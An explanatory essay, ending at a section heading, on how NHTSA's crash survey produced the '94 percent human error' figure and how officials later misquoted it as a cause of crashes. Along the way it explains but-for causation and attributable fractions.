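# The "94 percent human error" statistic and what it teaches about AI risk figures

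## What does it mean to say that a share of accidents is due to one cause?

An attribution statistic assigns a share of bad outcomes to one cause or kind of cause. For years, for example, US officials and companies said that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. The number came from a federal survey, and *The 94% Error* (2020), from the transport news site Streetsblog, pointed out that the survey included a warning against reading it that way. Public health has many figures of this kind, such as the share of cancers due to tobacco or of deaths due to diet, and people who write about artificial intelligence produce similar ones when they sort reported failures by type.

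These numbers are useful for prevention. Hauer (2020) argues in *Crash causation and prevention* that nobody can judge how promising a preventive measure is without knowing how often the various causes arise in crashes. But "due to" has several meanings, and the percentage can change a great deal depending on which one is used. A small invented example shows how.

### One hundred crashes

Suppose a county has 100 crashes in a year. Sixty required both a driver's mistake and a slick road. On a dry road the same mistake would not have caused a crash, and a careful driver would have crossed the slick patch safely. Another thirty required only the mistake, and the remaining ten required only the slick road, because no driver would have kept control.

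A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. The Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, a model US jury instruction for job discrimination cases, explains the idea with a road accident. The test is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. If one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, each lapse may be a but-for cause of the collision, and neither has to be the main cause.

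Here is that test applied to the county, next to a cruder method in which a clerk writes down only the last event before each crash.

| What the crash needed | Crashes | Prevented by correcting drivers | Prevented by fixing roads | Last event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake and slick road | 60 | 60 | 60 | Driver |
| Mistake only | 30 | 30 | 0 | Driver |
| Slick road only | 10 | 0 | 10 | Road |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 70 | Driver 90, road 10 |

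The but-for shares are 90 percent for drivers and 70 percent for roads. They correctly add up to 160 percent because 60 crashes count under both headings. Either remedy alone would have prevented those 60, so doing both would prevent 100 crashes, not 160.

The clerk's figures add up to 100, so they look like a complete account. The clerk wrote "driver" for all 60 mixed crashes because the driver's mistake came last, after the road had been slick all morning. The driver figure happens to match the but-for share, but the road figure is 60 too low. A county that set its budget by the clerk's table would expect road repair to prevent 10 crashes, when it would prevent 70.

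Totals above 100 percent are common in crash research. *Crash Causation, Countermeasures, and Policy Implications* (Shinar, 2019) compares six studies published between 1975 and 2016. In each, human causes accounted for 88 to 99 percent of crashes, and the human, environmental and vehicle shares added up to between 100 and 140 percent. In medicine, *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) notes that shares calculated one factor at a time will usually add up to more than 100 percent. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) argues that they must add up to more than 100 percent.

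The shares can also add up to exactly 100 percent, or to less. If 30 of 100 crashes needed only a mistake and the other 70 only a slick road, the total would be exactly 100. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a forest where lightning or an arsonist's match would each be enough to start a fire. If both strike, the forest would still have burned had only one done so. Neither is therefore a but-for cause, though it would be absurd to conclude that nothing caused the fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts hold each wrongdoer liable in such cases even though each one's act fails the but-for test. If every crash in a county had both a mistake and a slick road, and either would have been enough to cause it, the but-for shares would be zero for drivers and zero for roads.

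Krieger's history shows how badly people want the shares to add up. In 1981 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table of the causes of US cancer deaths in which the best estimates happened to add up to 97 percent. They had warned readers not to add the figures together, but readers did. When Peto reissued the table in 1985 with almost the same estimates, he added a line at the bottom giving the total as "200 or more". The clearest example Krieger cites is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that leads to intellectual disability only if a person has both a faulty gene and a diet containing phenylalanine, a component of most protein. Because both are necessary, 100 percent of the resulting disability is due to genes and 100 percent is due to environment.

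A contributing factor is, more loosely, anything that someone recorded as having made the outcome more likely or worse. Khattak, Ahmad and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Human Errors and Violations that Lead to Crashes*, used records of 673 crashes from a study that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. For distractions, coders following the study's manual judged whether the activity contributed to the event, "not whether the factor actually caused the event". Human factors were recorded in 93 percent of the crashes, road factors in 17 percent and vehicle factors in 1 percent. Both a human and a road factor were recorded in 98 crashes. These may not be like the county's 60 mixed crashes, because a list of contributing factors doesn't show whether a better road would have prevented any of them.

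The list of causes also depends on who draws it up. Shinar cites a 1937 account by Gilutz of 148 crashes in Oxfordshire, where the police found a human cause in 99 percent and engineers found road defects in 76 percent. Both could have been right, because a crash can have more than one cause.

### Why crashes alone are not enough

Suppose the radio was on in 94 percent of crashes. If it was also on in 94 percent of ordinary trips, then drivers crash as often with the radio on as with it off, and the figure doesn't help explain why crashes happen. To learn whether a factor matters, one needs to know the exposure, meaning how much of the activity took place, such as miles driven or trips made, and how much of it took place with the factor present.

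The measure that brings exposure in is the attributable fraction, the share of outcomes that would disappear if a given factor were gone and all else stayed the same. Levine defines it as the average risk in the whole population minus the risk among people without the factor, divided by the average risk. Let p be the share of trips with the factor, and let RR (relative risk) be the number of times by which the factor multiplies the risk. If the risk without the factor is r, the average risk is r(1 + p(RR − 1)). Subtract r, divide by the average, and r cancels:

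attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

This is the standard form in public health. *The economic burden of not meeting food recommendations in Canada*, for example, uses it to estimate how much disease comes from poor diet.

If a factor is present in a fifth of trips and makes a crash five times as likely, then p = 0.2 and RR = 5, and the formula gives 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent. Counting crashes gives the same result. Out of 100,000 trips, 80,000 lack the factor and, at one crash per 10,000 trips, produce 8 crashes. The other 20,000, at five times that rate, produce 10. Without the factor, all 100,000 trips would have produced 10 crashes instead of 18, and that difference of 8 is 44 percent of 18.

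The factor was present in 10 of the 18 crashes, or 56 percent. Removing it would have prevented only eight of them, because two of those ten drivers would have crashed anyway, at the ordinary rate. *Risk Estimate Model* (2020) gives a worked example with the same gap. If 11 percent of drivers are on the phone and phone use multiplies risk by four, phones are present in 33 percent of crashes but only 25 percent are attributable to them. A phone may also have contributed to a crash that would have happened without it, so Levine warns that the lower figure, the attributable fraction, usually understates how many cases a factor contributed to.

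The formula also shows that we can infer little from the 94 percent figure alone. If the factor causes the extra risk and is present in 94 percent of crashes, the attributable fraction still depends on how common the factor is in ordinary trips. The fraction is 93 percent if the factor is present in 10 percent of ordinary trips, 88 percent if it is present in 50 percent, 40 percent if it is present in 90 percent, and zero if it is present in 94 percent.

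This comparison cannot reveal a cause that is always present. Krieger quotes the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, every study would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if a hazard is present on every trip, such as a junction design that a whole country uses, there are no unexposed trips to compare with, even though the hazard may be a but-for cause of many crashes.

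Recorded driver error is much more common in crashes than in ordinary driving. Khattak and colleagues report at least one error or violation in 92.9 percent of crashes and in 9.9 percent of 7,589 samples of uneventful driving. With those two numbers, the formula gives an attributable fraction of about 92 percent. This result needs some caution, partly because 78 percent of the "crashes" were minor contacts or low-risk tire strikes. A bigger concern is what counted as an error. Recognition errors, which include distraction, appear in 39 percent of the crashes and in only 0.2 percent of the uneventful samples. Yet Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016), which draws on the same driving study, reports that drivers do something distracting more than half of the time. The most likely explanation is that glances away from the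 road were mostly recorded as errors when they had consequences. If so, the 9.9 percent is too low to serve as a measure of exposure.

Researchers who counted distraction itself got less dramatic results. Virginia Tech's team found that activities that take drivers' eyes off the road more than double the risk of a crash, compared with alert, attentive and sober driving. Jazayeri, Martinez and colleagues (2021) used the same study's data in *The Impact of driver distraction and secondary tasks* and found that, apart from phone use, distraction was almost equally common in trips that ended in a crash, trips with a near-crash and ordinary trips. The results may differ partly because the second analysis compared whole trips, and nearly everyone does something distracting over a whole trip.

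Defining a cause more broadly also tends to raise its share, while making it less useful to anyone deciding what to fix. Levine points out that one could report an attributable fraction of 100 percent for breast cancer by treating "being over 15" as the risk factor. "Human error" is more informative than that, but it covers both drivers who fall asleep and drivers who misjudge a gap in traffic.

### Four questions behind one percentage

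People often use a single percentage to answer four questions: what happened last, who is at fault, what would have prevented the harm, and what a new technology would prevent. In the county with 100 crashes, these questions have different answers.

The clerk asks what happened last, and 90 to 10 is a correct answer to that question. The US survey behind the 94 percent figure recorded something close to this. Its "critical reason" is the immediate reason for the event that made a crash unavoidable. Streetsblog quotes a warning that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor an assignment of fault.

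Fault depends on what people controlled and what they ought to have known. In *Wiggin v. Kingston*, a 1941 New Hampshire case, the court accepted that a slippery road and the car's speed had "united" to produce a skid, then considered what the driver could control. Halpern illustrates the difference between cause and blame with a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor may not be to blame if there was no way to know about the side effect. The county's figures don't show what anyone controlled or should have known. The road authority may share the fault for 70 crashes if it had known about the slick surfaces for months, or for none if every slick patch came from oil spilled minutes earlier, but the but-for shares are the same in both cases. Everyday language blurs the difference between cause and fault because, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of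 Philosophy's *Causation in the law* explains, "cause" can mean any condition that contributed or only the one the speaker judges most important.

A perfect remedy for driver error would prevent 90 of the county's crashes, and a perfect remedy for road faults would prevent 70, but nobody has a way to correct all drivers. Levine argues that calling a share of disease "preventable" means nothing until someone names the intervention, since reducing obesity through diet and exercise would change death rates differently from reducing it through liposuction. Speed cameras and drowsiness alarms would likewise prevent different crashes among the 90. The remedy also doesn't have to target the cause directly. Shinar gives the example of grooves cut along the edge of a road to counteract fatigue and distraction. Road work might therefore prevent even some of the 30 crashes that needed only a driver's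 mistake.

A new technology brings failures of its own. Robohub's *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* (2014) noted that automation "shifts some error from driver to designer". Suppose the county replaces all its drivers with an automated system that avoids 80 percent of their mistakes but adds 10 crashes of a new kind. The system prevents 72 crashes, so the yearly total falls from 100 to 38. A worse system, which avoids half of the mistakes and adds 50 new crashes, would raise the total to 105. In both cases, 90 percent of the county's crashes before the change would not have happened without a driver's mistake.

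## How was the 94 percent figure produced?

The figure comes from a survey that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ran from 2005 to 2007. Researchers went to the scenes of several thousand crashes and chose a single "critical reason" for nearly every one. In about 94 percent of the crashes, they attributed that reason to a driver.

In the 1970s, another study funded by NHTSA found human causes in 92.6 percent of accidents. The two figures are close, but the investigators in each study followed different rules, and the older study kept information that the newer figure leaves out.

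### The Indiana study

From 1971 to 1975, a team at Indiana University investigated road accidents in Monroe County, Indiana, at three levels of detail. *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1977; printed by NHTSA in 1979) describes the work. The team gathered police reports and licensing records for the whole county, sent technicians to the scenes of 2,258 accidents, and had specialists study 420 of those in depth. For the in-depth cases, a psychologist or sociologist interviewed the drivers, an engineer inspected the vehicles in the project's garage, and a reconstruction specialist worked out speeds and paths from the physical evidence. The specialists then met to agree on the causes and rated each one as certain (roughly 95 percent confidence), probable (roughly 80 percent) or possible.

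The team counted something as a cause only if it passed the but-for test and was a deficiency, meaning that the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings fell below a standard. The standard for drivers was someone alert and sober who practiced good defensive driving. For vehicles, it was the performance that manufacturers built in at the time, and for the surroundings, it was good visibility and clear, dry roads.

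Treat and colleagues called these standards somewhat arbitrary, and the choice of standards affects the percentages. A car that worked as well as it did when new could not count as a cause, however poor its brakes would look today, but a driver could count as one despite driving no worse than most people. The team wrote that they would have listed many more vehicle causes if they had assumed that a normal car came with radar-operated anti-lock brakes.

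These are the in-depth team's results, as percentages of the 420 accidents:

| Kind of cause | Definite | At least probable | At least possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.7 | 92.6 | 97.9 |
| Environmental | 12.4 | 33.8 | 46.0 |
| Vehicle | 4.5 | 12.6 | 25.2 |

The middle column adds up to 139 percent because many accidents had more than one kind of cause. Human factors were the only probable cause in 57.1 percent of accidents. In another 35.5 percent, the team found a human factor together with a problem in the vehicle or the surroundings, usually the surroundings. The results also depend heavily on how sure the team had to be to count something as a cause, and the vehicle share is more than five times as large in the last column as in the first.

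Treat and colleagues acknowledged that their team's judgments were subjective and had not been checked against an outside standard. They noted that drivers remember the last seconds before an accident poorly, and that an interviewer can unintentionally distort those memories. They cited an experiment in which people who had watched a film of a collision were more likely to report broken glass, which wasn't there, if the interviewer said the cars had "smashed" rather than "hit". They also cited research showing that people who know how a case turned out overestimate how predictable it was. They therefore warned that removing a cause would not necessarily prevent the share of accidents they had assigned to it.

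### British accidents and American trucks

A team at Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory reached similar numbers at about the same time, without knowing of the Indiana work. Sabey and Staughton (1975) presented the research at a conference in London in *Interacting roles of road environment vehicle and road user in accidents*, and Sabey and Taylor (1980) later set out the figures in *The Known Risks We Run*. The team assessed 2,042 accidents and found that a road user's error or impairment was a main contributory factor in 95 percent, a road or environmental factor in 28 percent, and a vehicle factor in 8.5 percent. These add up to 131.5 percent because some accidents had more than one kind of factor. Road users were the only contributors in 65 percent of accidents.

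The British 95 percent and the Indiana 92.6 percent do not measure quite the same thing. Sabey and Taylor counted something as a main contributory factor if the accident would have been less likely, or at least less serious, without it, which is easier to satisfy than a but-for test. The British team judged blame separately, and considered 40 percent of the 3,665 drivers to be victims even though nearly every accident involved some road user's error.

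In 1979 a member of Parliament asked what proportion of accidents were caused by inadequate roads. The minister Kenneth Clarke replied that 2.5 percent were wholly due to the road environment, and that another 25.5 percent involved the road environment together with road user errors or vehicle defects (Hansard, 1979). The share for roads could therefore be 2.5 percent or 28 percent, depending on whether the mixed accidents were counted.

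In the American truck study that followed decades later, coders gave each crash only one "critical reason", even when several things had gone wrong. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, worked with NHTSA to investigate 967 crashes from 2001 to 2003 that involved a large truck and killed or injured someone. FMCSA's *Report to Congress on the Large Truck Crash Causation Study* (2006) explains that the critical reason would usually be something about a driver because, unless the vehicle or road fails catastrophically, the driver is "effectively the last party who can intervene". Coders who look for the last failure will therefore tend to find a human one, whatever else went wrong earlier.

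In FMCSA's *The Large Truck Crash Causation Study*, a short summary of the results, the driver accounts for 87 percent of the critical reasons assigned to trucks, the vehicle for 10 percent and the environment for the remaining 2 or 3 percent. An estimated 141,000 trucks were in the kind of crash studied during the study period, and coders assigned no critical reason to 64,000 of them, so truck drivers were not the critical reason in 87 percent of truck crashes. In a press release, FMCSA gave a figure of 88 percent of crashes for drivers of all kinds of vehicle. Inspectors also recorded brake problems in almost 30 percent of the trucks, but the coders noted such problems without judging whether they had anything to do with the crash.

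### Which crashes the survey covered

In 2005, Congress authorized a survey of ordinary passenger vehicles, and NHTSA used much the same coding scheme for it. The agency wanted the data mainly to help develop and evaluate technology that prevents crashes, such as lane departure warnings and electronic stability control. Such devices act in the last few seconds before a crash, so it makes sense to look closely at those seconds.

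In NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a report to Congress, the agency lists the conditions that a crash had to meet:

- It happened on a public road between 6 a.m. and midnight.
- Dispatchers had sent an ambulance crew.
- The police, and at least one of the first three vehicles involved, were still at the scene when the researcher arrived.
- At least one of the first three vehicles was a car or other light passenger vehicle with enough damage to need towing.
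- A completed police report was available.

These conditions exclude most minor collisions and the small hours, when tired and drunk drivers make up more of the traffic. The survey still includes crashes in which no one was badly hurt. About 48 percent of the drivers had no injury, and 0.8 percent died.

NHTSA sampled crashes in four stages. It selected geographical areas, then a six-hour block of the day in each area, then days of the week, and finally individual crashes. It was more likely to choose times and days that had more crashes in the previous year. During a selected period, the researchers monitored police and ambulance radio and drove to each crash in turn until they found one that met the study's criteria.

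Each crash in the sample then received a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection, so a crash with a 1 in 400 chance stands for 400 crashes. The average weight was also about 400, since the 5,471 crashes in the report to Congress represent an estimated 2,189,166 crashes nationwide. NHTSA's *The National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*, a research note from December 2008, gives a final count of 5,470, one fewer than the report.

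The researchers tried to reach the scene before anyone cleared it, because skid marks vanish, tow trucks take vehicles away and drivers revise their accounts. They gave priority to interviewing drivers, passengers and witnesses. If a driver was too badly hurt to talk, they looked for someone who could answer for the driver. They asked about the trip, the driver's sleep and emotional state, the vehicle and the road, and they recorded at least 600 pieces of information about each crash.

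### One reason per crash

NHTSA organized all this using a scheme that K. Perchonok had proposed in a 1972 report for the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The scheme treats a crash as a simplified chain of events ending with the "critical event", which comes before the first injury or damage.

The critical event is the action or event that put a vehicle on a course that made the collision unavoidable, given reasonable driving skill. A car drifting over the lane line is one example. The critical reason is the immediate reason for that event, often the last failure in the chain, such as the driver falling asleep. Researchers normally chose one critical reason per crash and assigned it to one vehicle. Associated factors are other conditions present in the crash, such as rain, worn tires, fatigue or a conversation with a passenger. Researchers could list as many as they found, but did not judge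 whether any had contributed to the crash.

In one of the worked cases in NHTSA's report, a pickup truck was overtaking a minivan on a curving urban highway in the rain. Its two rear tires had only 1/32 inch of tread left. The driver downshifted to accelerate, felt the rear end slip and lost control. The truck spun in front of the minivan, hit a concrete barrier, bounced back and struck the minivan's side. The researcher listed the tires, the rain, the wet road and an unsuccessful evasive action as associated factors. The critical reason was a driver decision error, "too fast for conditions".

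NHTSA uses this crash as its example of a vehicle deficiency, but a crash coded this way counts toward the driver's share, not the vehicle's. The driver might have kept control at the same speed with good tires, or at a lower speed with the same bad tires. If both are true, the speed and the tires were each but-for causes, and the Indiana team would have listed both. The survey's researcher also recorded both, but could choose only one as the critical reason.

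In another case, a woman driving home from work came to a four-way intersection where overgrown leaves and branches completely covered the stop sign. She said she had looked for a sign or signal and, seeing none, drove on. Her car hit the side of an SUV that had the right of way. The researcher noted that she didn't know the road well and was thinking about an appointment, but coded the critical reason to the roadway, as a defective sign, rather than to the driver.

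The two cases seem to differ in whether a reasonable driver could have done better. Drivers can slow down in heavy rain, but they can't obey a sign they can't see. The distinction is sensible, but it brings the critical reason closer to a judgment of fault than NHTSA's definition suggests.

It is also hard to apply consistently. In a third case, a truck blocked the view between two cars at a T-intersection. One driver turned left, wrongly assuming the way was clear, and the researcher coded this as a driver decision error, "turned with obstructed view". In a fourth, a driver turning left at night misjudged a gap while dazzled by headlights. The researcher coded this as driver misjudgment and listed the glare as an associated factor. Yet in 24 other crashes in the sample, researchers coded glare itself as the critical reason.

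Even one such choice can change the total. In the final data, "too fast for conditions" was the critical reason in an estimated 173,000 crashes, while slick roads were the critical reason in only about 26,000. If researchers had coded all of the "too fast for conditions" crashes to the road or the weather, the driver's share would have fallen from 94 percent to about 86 percent. That would have described many of those crashes less accurately, since the drivers could have slowed down.

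### The 2015 table

Neither of NHTSA's 2008 documents states the driver's overall share. The report to Congress says only that researchers attributed the critical reason to the driver "in a large proportion of the crashes", and anyone who wanted a percentage had to divide the totals in its tables. The 94 percent appears in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a two-page summary by Santokh Singh, a statistician working for the agency under contract. Its main table gives these figures, with margins at the 95 percent confidence level:

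| Where the critical reason lay | Share of crashes | Margin, in points | Estimated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 94% | 2.2 either way | 2,046,000 |
| Road or weather | 2% | 1.3 either way | 52,000 |
| Vehicle | 2% | 0.7 either way | 44,000 |
| Not determined | 2% | 1.4 either way | 47,000 |
| All crashes | 100% | | 2,189,000 |

The driver's share of 94 percent is slightly high. Dividing 2,046,000 by 2,189,000 gives 93.5 percent, and the more exact totals in the December 2008 note give slightly less, which would normally round to 93. Singh may have rounded up so that the column would add to 100. He seems to have done the same in his table of driver errors, which lists 11 percent for a category that the 2008 note puts at 10.3. The rounding matters little given the margin of 2.2 points. Leaving out crashes with an unknown reason would have changed the figure more, raising the driver's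 share to 95.5 percent.

The margins cover only how far the result might differ if NHTSA had sampled other crashes, not disagreement about how to code crashes. A different convention for coding wet roads could shift the driver's share by several times the printed margin.

The shares add up to 100 percent, where the Indiana figures added up to 139, because each crash has only one critical reason. Applying this rule to the Indiana data shows how much it alone changes the shares. Suppose someone went back to the 420 accidents and attributed to the driver every one in which the in-depth team had found a probable human factor, as the clerk in the county example did. The driver's share would stay at 92.6 percent. The environment would keep only the accidents that had no human factor, so its share would drop from 33.8 percent to between 3.3 and 4.5 percent, depending on how the few accidents with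 both an environmental and a vehicle factor were assigned. The vehicle share would drop from 12.6 percent to between 2.4 and 3.6 percent. The result would look very much like Singh's table.

A table reading 94, 2 and 2 is therefore compatible with roads playing a part in a third of crashes. The crashes of 2005 to 2007 may still have had a different mixture of causes from those in one Indiana county in the 1970s.

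The associated factors give some idea of what the single critical reason leaves out. In the sample, tires or wheels were the critical reason in 56 crashes, but researchers noted a tire or wheel deficiency on 526 vehicles. A slick road was the critical reason in 58 crashes, but researchers recorded a wet, slick or similar road surface for 1,148 vehicles. These comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat, because two vehicles that collide on the same wet road count twice. The larger numbers also aren't counts of causes, because the researchers didn't judge whether the factors had contributed to the crashes.

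### What counted as a driver's reason

Singh also broke down the crashes in which the critical reason was assigned to the driver. The last column below converts his figures into shares of all crashes.

| Type of driver-related reason | Examples | Share of driver-coded crashes | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition error | Distraction, failing to look properly | 41% ± 2.2 | 39% |
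| Decision error | Driving too fast for a curve, misjudging a gap | 33% ± 3.7 | 31% |
| Performance error | Overcorrecting, poor steering | 11% ± 2.7 | 10% |
| Non-performance error | Falling asleep, heart attack | 7% ± 1.0 | 7% |
| Other | | 8% ± 1.9 | 7% |

The most common reason was "inadequate surveillance", which accounts for about a fifth of the driver-coded crashes. It means the driver either failed to look or looked but did not see. A driver who never checks the side road might respond to training or a fine, while one who checks and misses a motorcycle might need a better junction or a warning device.

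Deliberate bad driving makes up a small part of the total. In the December 2008 note, illegal maneuvers account for 3.8 percent of the driver-coded crashes and aggressive driving for 1.4 percent. Sabey and Taylor also found that most driver errors in Britain were deficiencies in drivers' actions rather than recklessness or aggression. Heart attacks and other physical impairments account for 2.4 percent. These count toward the 94 percent too, although few people would call a heart attack a human error.

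Alcohol doesn't appear in the list because the critical reason describes only the last failure. Coders enter whatever made that failure more likely in another part of the record. In one example from FMCSA's truck report, the driver of an SUV turned left into the path of a tow truck. Coders recorded alcohol use and fatigue as associated factors, but the critical reason was that the driver had failed to look or had looked and not seen.

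### Inspections and warnings

The 2 percent attributed to vehicles may not account for internal faults that led to crashes. Singh wrote that researchers did not inspect vehicles in detail and mostly inferred vehicle-related reasons from what they could see on the outside, so they cited mainly visible parts such as tires.

The Indiana study gives a rough idea of what such an approach can miss. The technicians who went to the scene named a vehicle factor as a probable cause in 9.1 percent of their 2,258 accidents. The in-depth team, which had a garage, did so in 12.6 percent of its 420. For brakes that pulled unevenly, which is hard to spot at the roadside, the figures were 0.3 and 1.9 percent. The two groups of accidents weren't identical, so inspection may not explain the whole gap, and cars had changed a great deal by 2005. Still, the gap suggests that the survey's 2 percent is too low,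 though probably not by enough to change the overall result under a rule that favors the last failure.

NHTSA acknowledged that the choice of a critical reason "can be subjective". As safeguards, a second member of the research team reviewed each case, and staff at one of two regional centers checked it again. But none of the agency's three documents reports inter-rater agreement, meaning how often two researchers who looked at the same crash independently would have chosen the same reason. Readers therefore can't tell how common ambiguous cases like the dazzled driver were.

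The agency was much more emphatic about cause and fault. Its 2008 report to Congress warned five times against treating the critical reason and the survey's other crash codes as the cause of a crash. Near the top of his summary, Singh wrote in italics that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". He added that the researchers did not intend to blame the driver in any of the crashes where the critical reason was assigned to the driver, and he attached similar warnings to the vehicle and environment figures.

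NHTSA thought the data could help reveal causes, but only through further statistical analysis. That analysis would also need data on ordinary trips, which the researchers did not observe. Without a measure of exposure, the survey can't be used to calculate an attributable fraction for any kind of driver error, or for human error as a whole.

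## How did the survey result come to be quoted as the cause of crashes?

NHTSA officials were quoting the survey before Singh's summary appeared in 2015. Bryant Walker Smith noted in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* that they commonly called human error "the critical reason for 93% of crashes", and several told him that they deliberately avoided mentioning causation. But by September 2016, the head of the agency was saying that human choice or error caused 94 percent of crashes.

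The layout of the NHTSA summary made this slip easier. The opening paragraph contains the 94 percent, the margin of error and the phrase "causal chain", but the warning comes only after the introduction. That paragraph also calls the critical reason "the last event in the crash causal chain", while the later definition says only that it is "often" the last failure.

### From "critical reason" to "caused by"

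In January 2016, Mark Rosekind, then NHTSA's administrator, said at the Washington Auto Show that a "human mistake" was the "critical factor" in 94 percent of fatal crashes, according to FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016). The survey's figure covered all the crashes in its sample, few of which killed a driver. FleetOwner was mostly paraphrasing, so the reference to fatal crashes may have been the reporter's error.

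NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016), the transcript of a speech Rosekind gave in San Francisco that July, quotes him as saying that 94 was the percentage of crashes "that can be tied back to a human choice or error". "Tied back to" is vague enough to be defensible, since it could mean only that someone made a mistake at some point. But the word "choice" was new, and Rosekind's examples included drunk drivers, a driver speeding through a school zone and a man who hit a tree while trying to catch a Pokémon. Deliberate bad driving accounted for only a small part of the survey's 94 percent.

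Rosekind added that if there were a way to account for all those human choices, it might be possible to prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes. Two months later, *Breaking news* (2016), a blog post by the law firm Michigan Auto Law, quoted 19 in 20 as the share of crashes that automated vehicles promised to prevent or mitigate, but left out his condition.

On September 20, 2016, the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, released its first policy on automated vehicles, *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016). Within four days, the department and NHTSA had described the same result in four ways. The policy states that 94 percent of crashes "can be tied to" a human choice or error. In the press release, *U.S. DOT Issues Federal Policy for Safe Testing and Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (2016), Rosekind said that they "are caused by" one. In a list of questions and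 answers, the department wrote "caused in some way by". Three days later, in the Federal Register, NHTSA said that its data "suggest" that 94 percent of crashes can be tied to a human choice or behavior.

"Caused in some way by" allows for other causes, such as a wet road or bad tires, while "caused by" without that qualifier sounds like a complete explanation. All four phrases go further than the survey, whose researchers recorded which failure came last but did not judge what caused the crash. The officials used weak and strong wordings in the same week, apparently interchangeably, so they don't seem to have been moving step by step toward a stronger claim.

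They also kept putting the 94 percent next to the number of road deaths. Rosekind's speech and the policy both gave the two figures together to explain the government's interest in automation. The two are easily confused, and one of the endorsements that Michigan Auto Law collected applied the percentage to deaths, giving the year's 35,200 deaths "with 94 percent of those the result of human error or choice". By February 2017, the department's web page on *Automated Vehicles* also mentioned deaths and the 94 percent in one sentence. It still applied the percentage to "crashes" but dropped "or error", so it tied 94 percent of crashes to "human choice" alone.

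### The 2017 hearing and Secretary Chao

At a House subcommittee hearing on road safety on July 18, 2017, NHTSA's acting deputy administrator, Jack Danielson, said that "94 percent of serious crashes are the result of human choices", according to the House transcript. His examples were distraction, impairment by alcohol or drugs, speeding and fatigue. A little later he said that automated driving systems could address the "critical cause" of over 90 percent of serious crashes. The survey's term was "critical reason", and NHTSA had told readers not to interpret it as the cause of a crash.

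Eleanor Holmes Norton, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked why the US had twice the traffic death rate of 19 other high-income countries. Danielson mentioned a rise in driving and said there was no single cause. He then attributed more than nine in ten serious crashes to "human choice and error", and said this was why NHTSA spent two-thirds of its budget on state grants aimed at behavior. That percentage can't by itself explain the higher US death rate, because a high share of human error isn't unique to the US. British investigators in the 1970s had found road users' errors or impairment in 95 percent of accidents.

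Bella Dinh-Zarr, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates transport disasters, testified that more than 90 percent of crashes "can be attributed to driver error". The other witnesses were unlikely to object. Less than five years later, the NTSB's chair demanded that the government stop using the statistic.

Elaine Chao, who became Transportation Secretary in 2017, used several versions of the statistic. In her foreword to the U.S. Department of Transportation's revised policy that year, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, she called human error the "major factor" in 94 percent of all fatal crashes and wrote that automation would address their "root cause". According to the executive summary on the next page, 9 out of 10 "serious" crashes occur "due to human behavior". In January 2018, she told Fox Business that 94 percent of accidents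 "occur because of human error", as Streetsblog reported. On another occasion, she said that 94 percent of accidents "involve driver error", according to *Driverless car proponents love this stat. Too bad it's a wreck*, a Popular Science excerpt from a 2019 book by Dan Albert. This last version is the mildest of the four and the closest to something the survey could support.

Other people repeated the claim in good faith and attributed it to NHTSA. Hersman, testifying to the Senate for the nonprofit National Safety Council, credited the agency with an estimate that 94 percent of fatal crashes "have an element of human error". In October 2017, the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* stated that a NHTSA study "has shown that 94% of crashes are due to human errors". Members of Congress rely on that service for neutral briefings, so a reader would have had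 little reason to check the claim.

### Were the crashes serious?

The survey gives some support to the word "serious". Every crash in it brought an ambulance crew to the scene and left at least one vehicle needing a tow. But NHTSA also published the drivers' injuries in its 2008 report:

| Injury recorded by police | Share of drivers |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| Possible | 21.9% |
| Not incapacitating | 14.0% |
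| Incapacitating | 10.5% |
| Killed | 0.8% |
| Unknown | 4.5% |

About one driver in nine was killed or incapacitated. That is a share of drivers, not of crashes, because an unhurt driver may have been in a crash that killed someone else. But the survey represents about 3.9 million drivers in 2.2 million crashes, so at most a fifth of the crashes killed or incapacitated a driver.

Neither the 2008 report nor Singh's summary breaks down the critical reasons by crash severity. The overall result is weak evidence about the worst crashes, because there were so few of them. Researchers found a critical reason other than the driver, or could not determine one, in about 6.5 percent of crashes, and only about 1.4 percent of crashes killed a driver. Drivers could therefore have been the critical reason in all of those fatal crashes or in none of them. In the larger group of crashes that killed or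 incapacitated a driver, the driver's share could be anywhere from about 68 to 100 percent.

Drivers' share of critical reasons was probably high in serious and fatal crashes. It was 88 percent in the federal truck study, which covered only crashes that killed or injured someone. But the published survey results contain no 94 percent figure for either serious or fatal crashes.

None of the officials repeated Singh's margin of error, which was 2.2 percentage points either way. Danielson's "over 90 percent" was safer than the exact number. But Streetsblog found the National Center for Rural Road Safety, a federally funded consortium, telling the public that "over 94 percent" of crashes "are caused by human errors", which turned the middle of the range into its minimum.

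### State agencies and the "critical and tragic fact"

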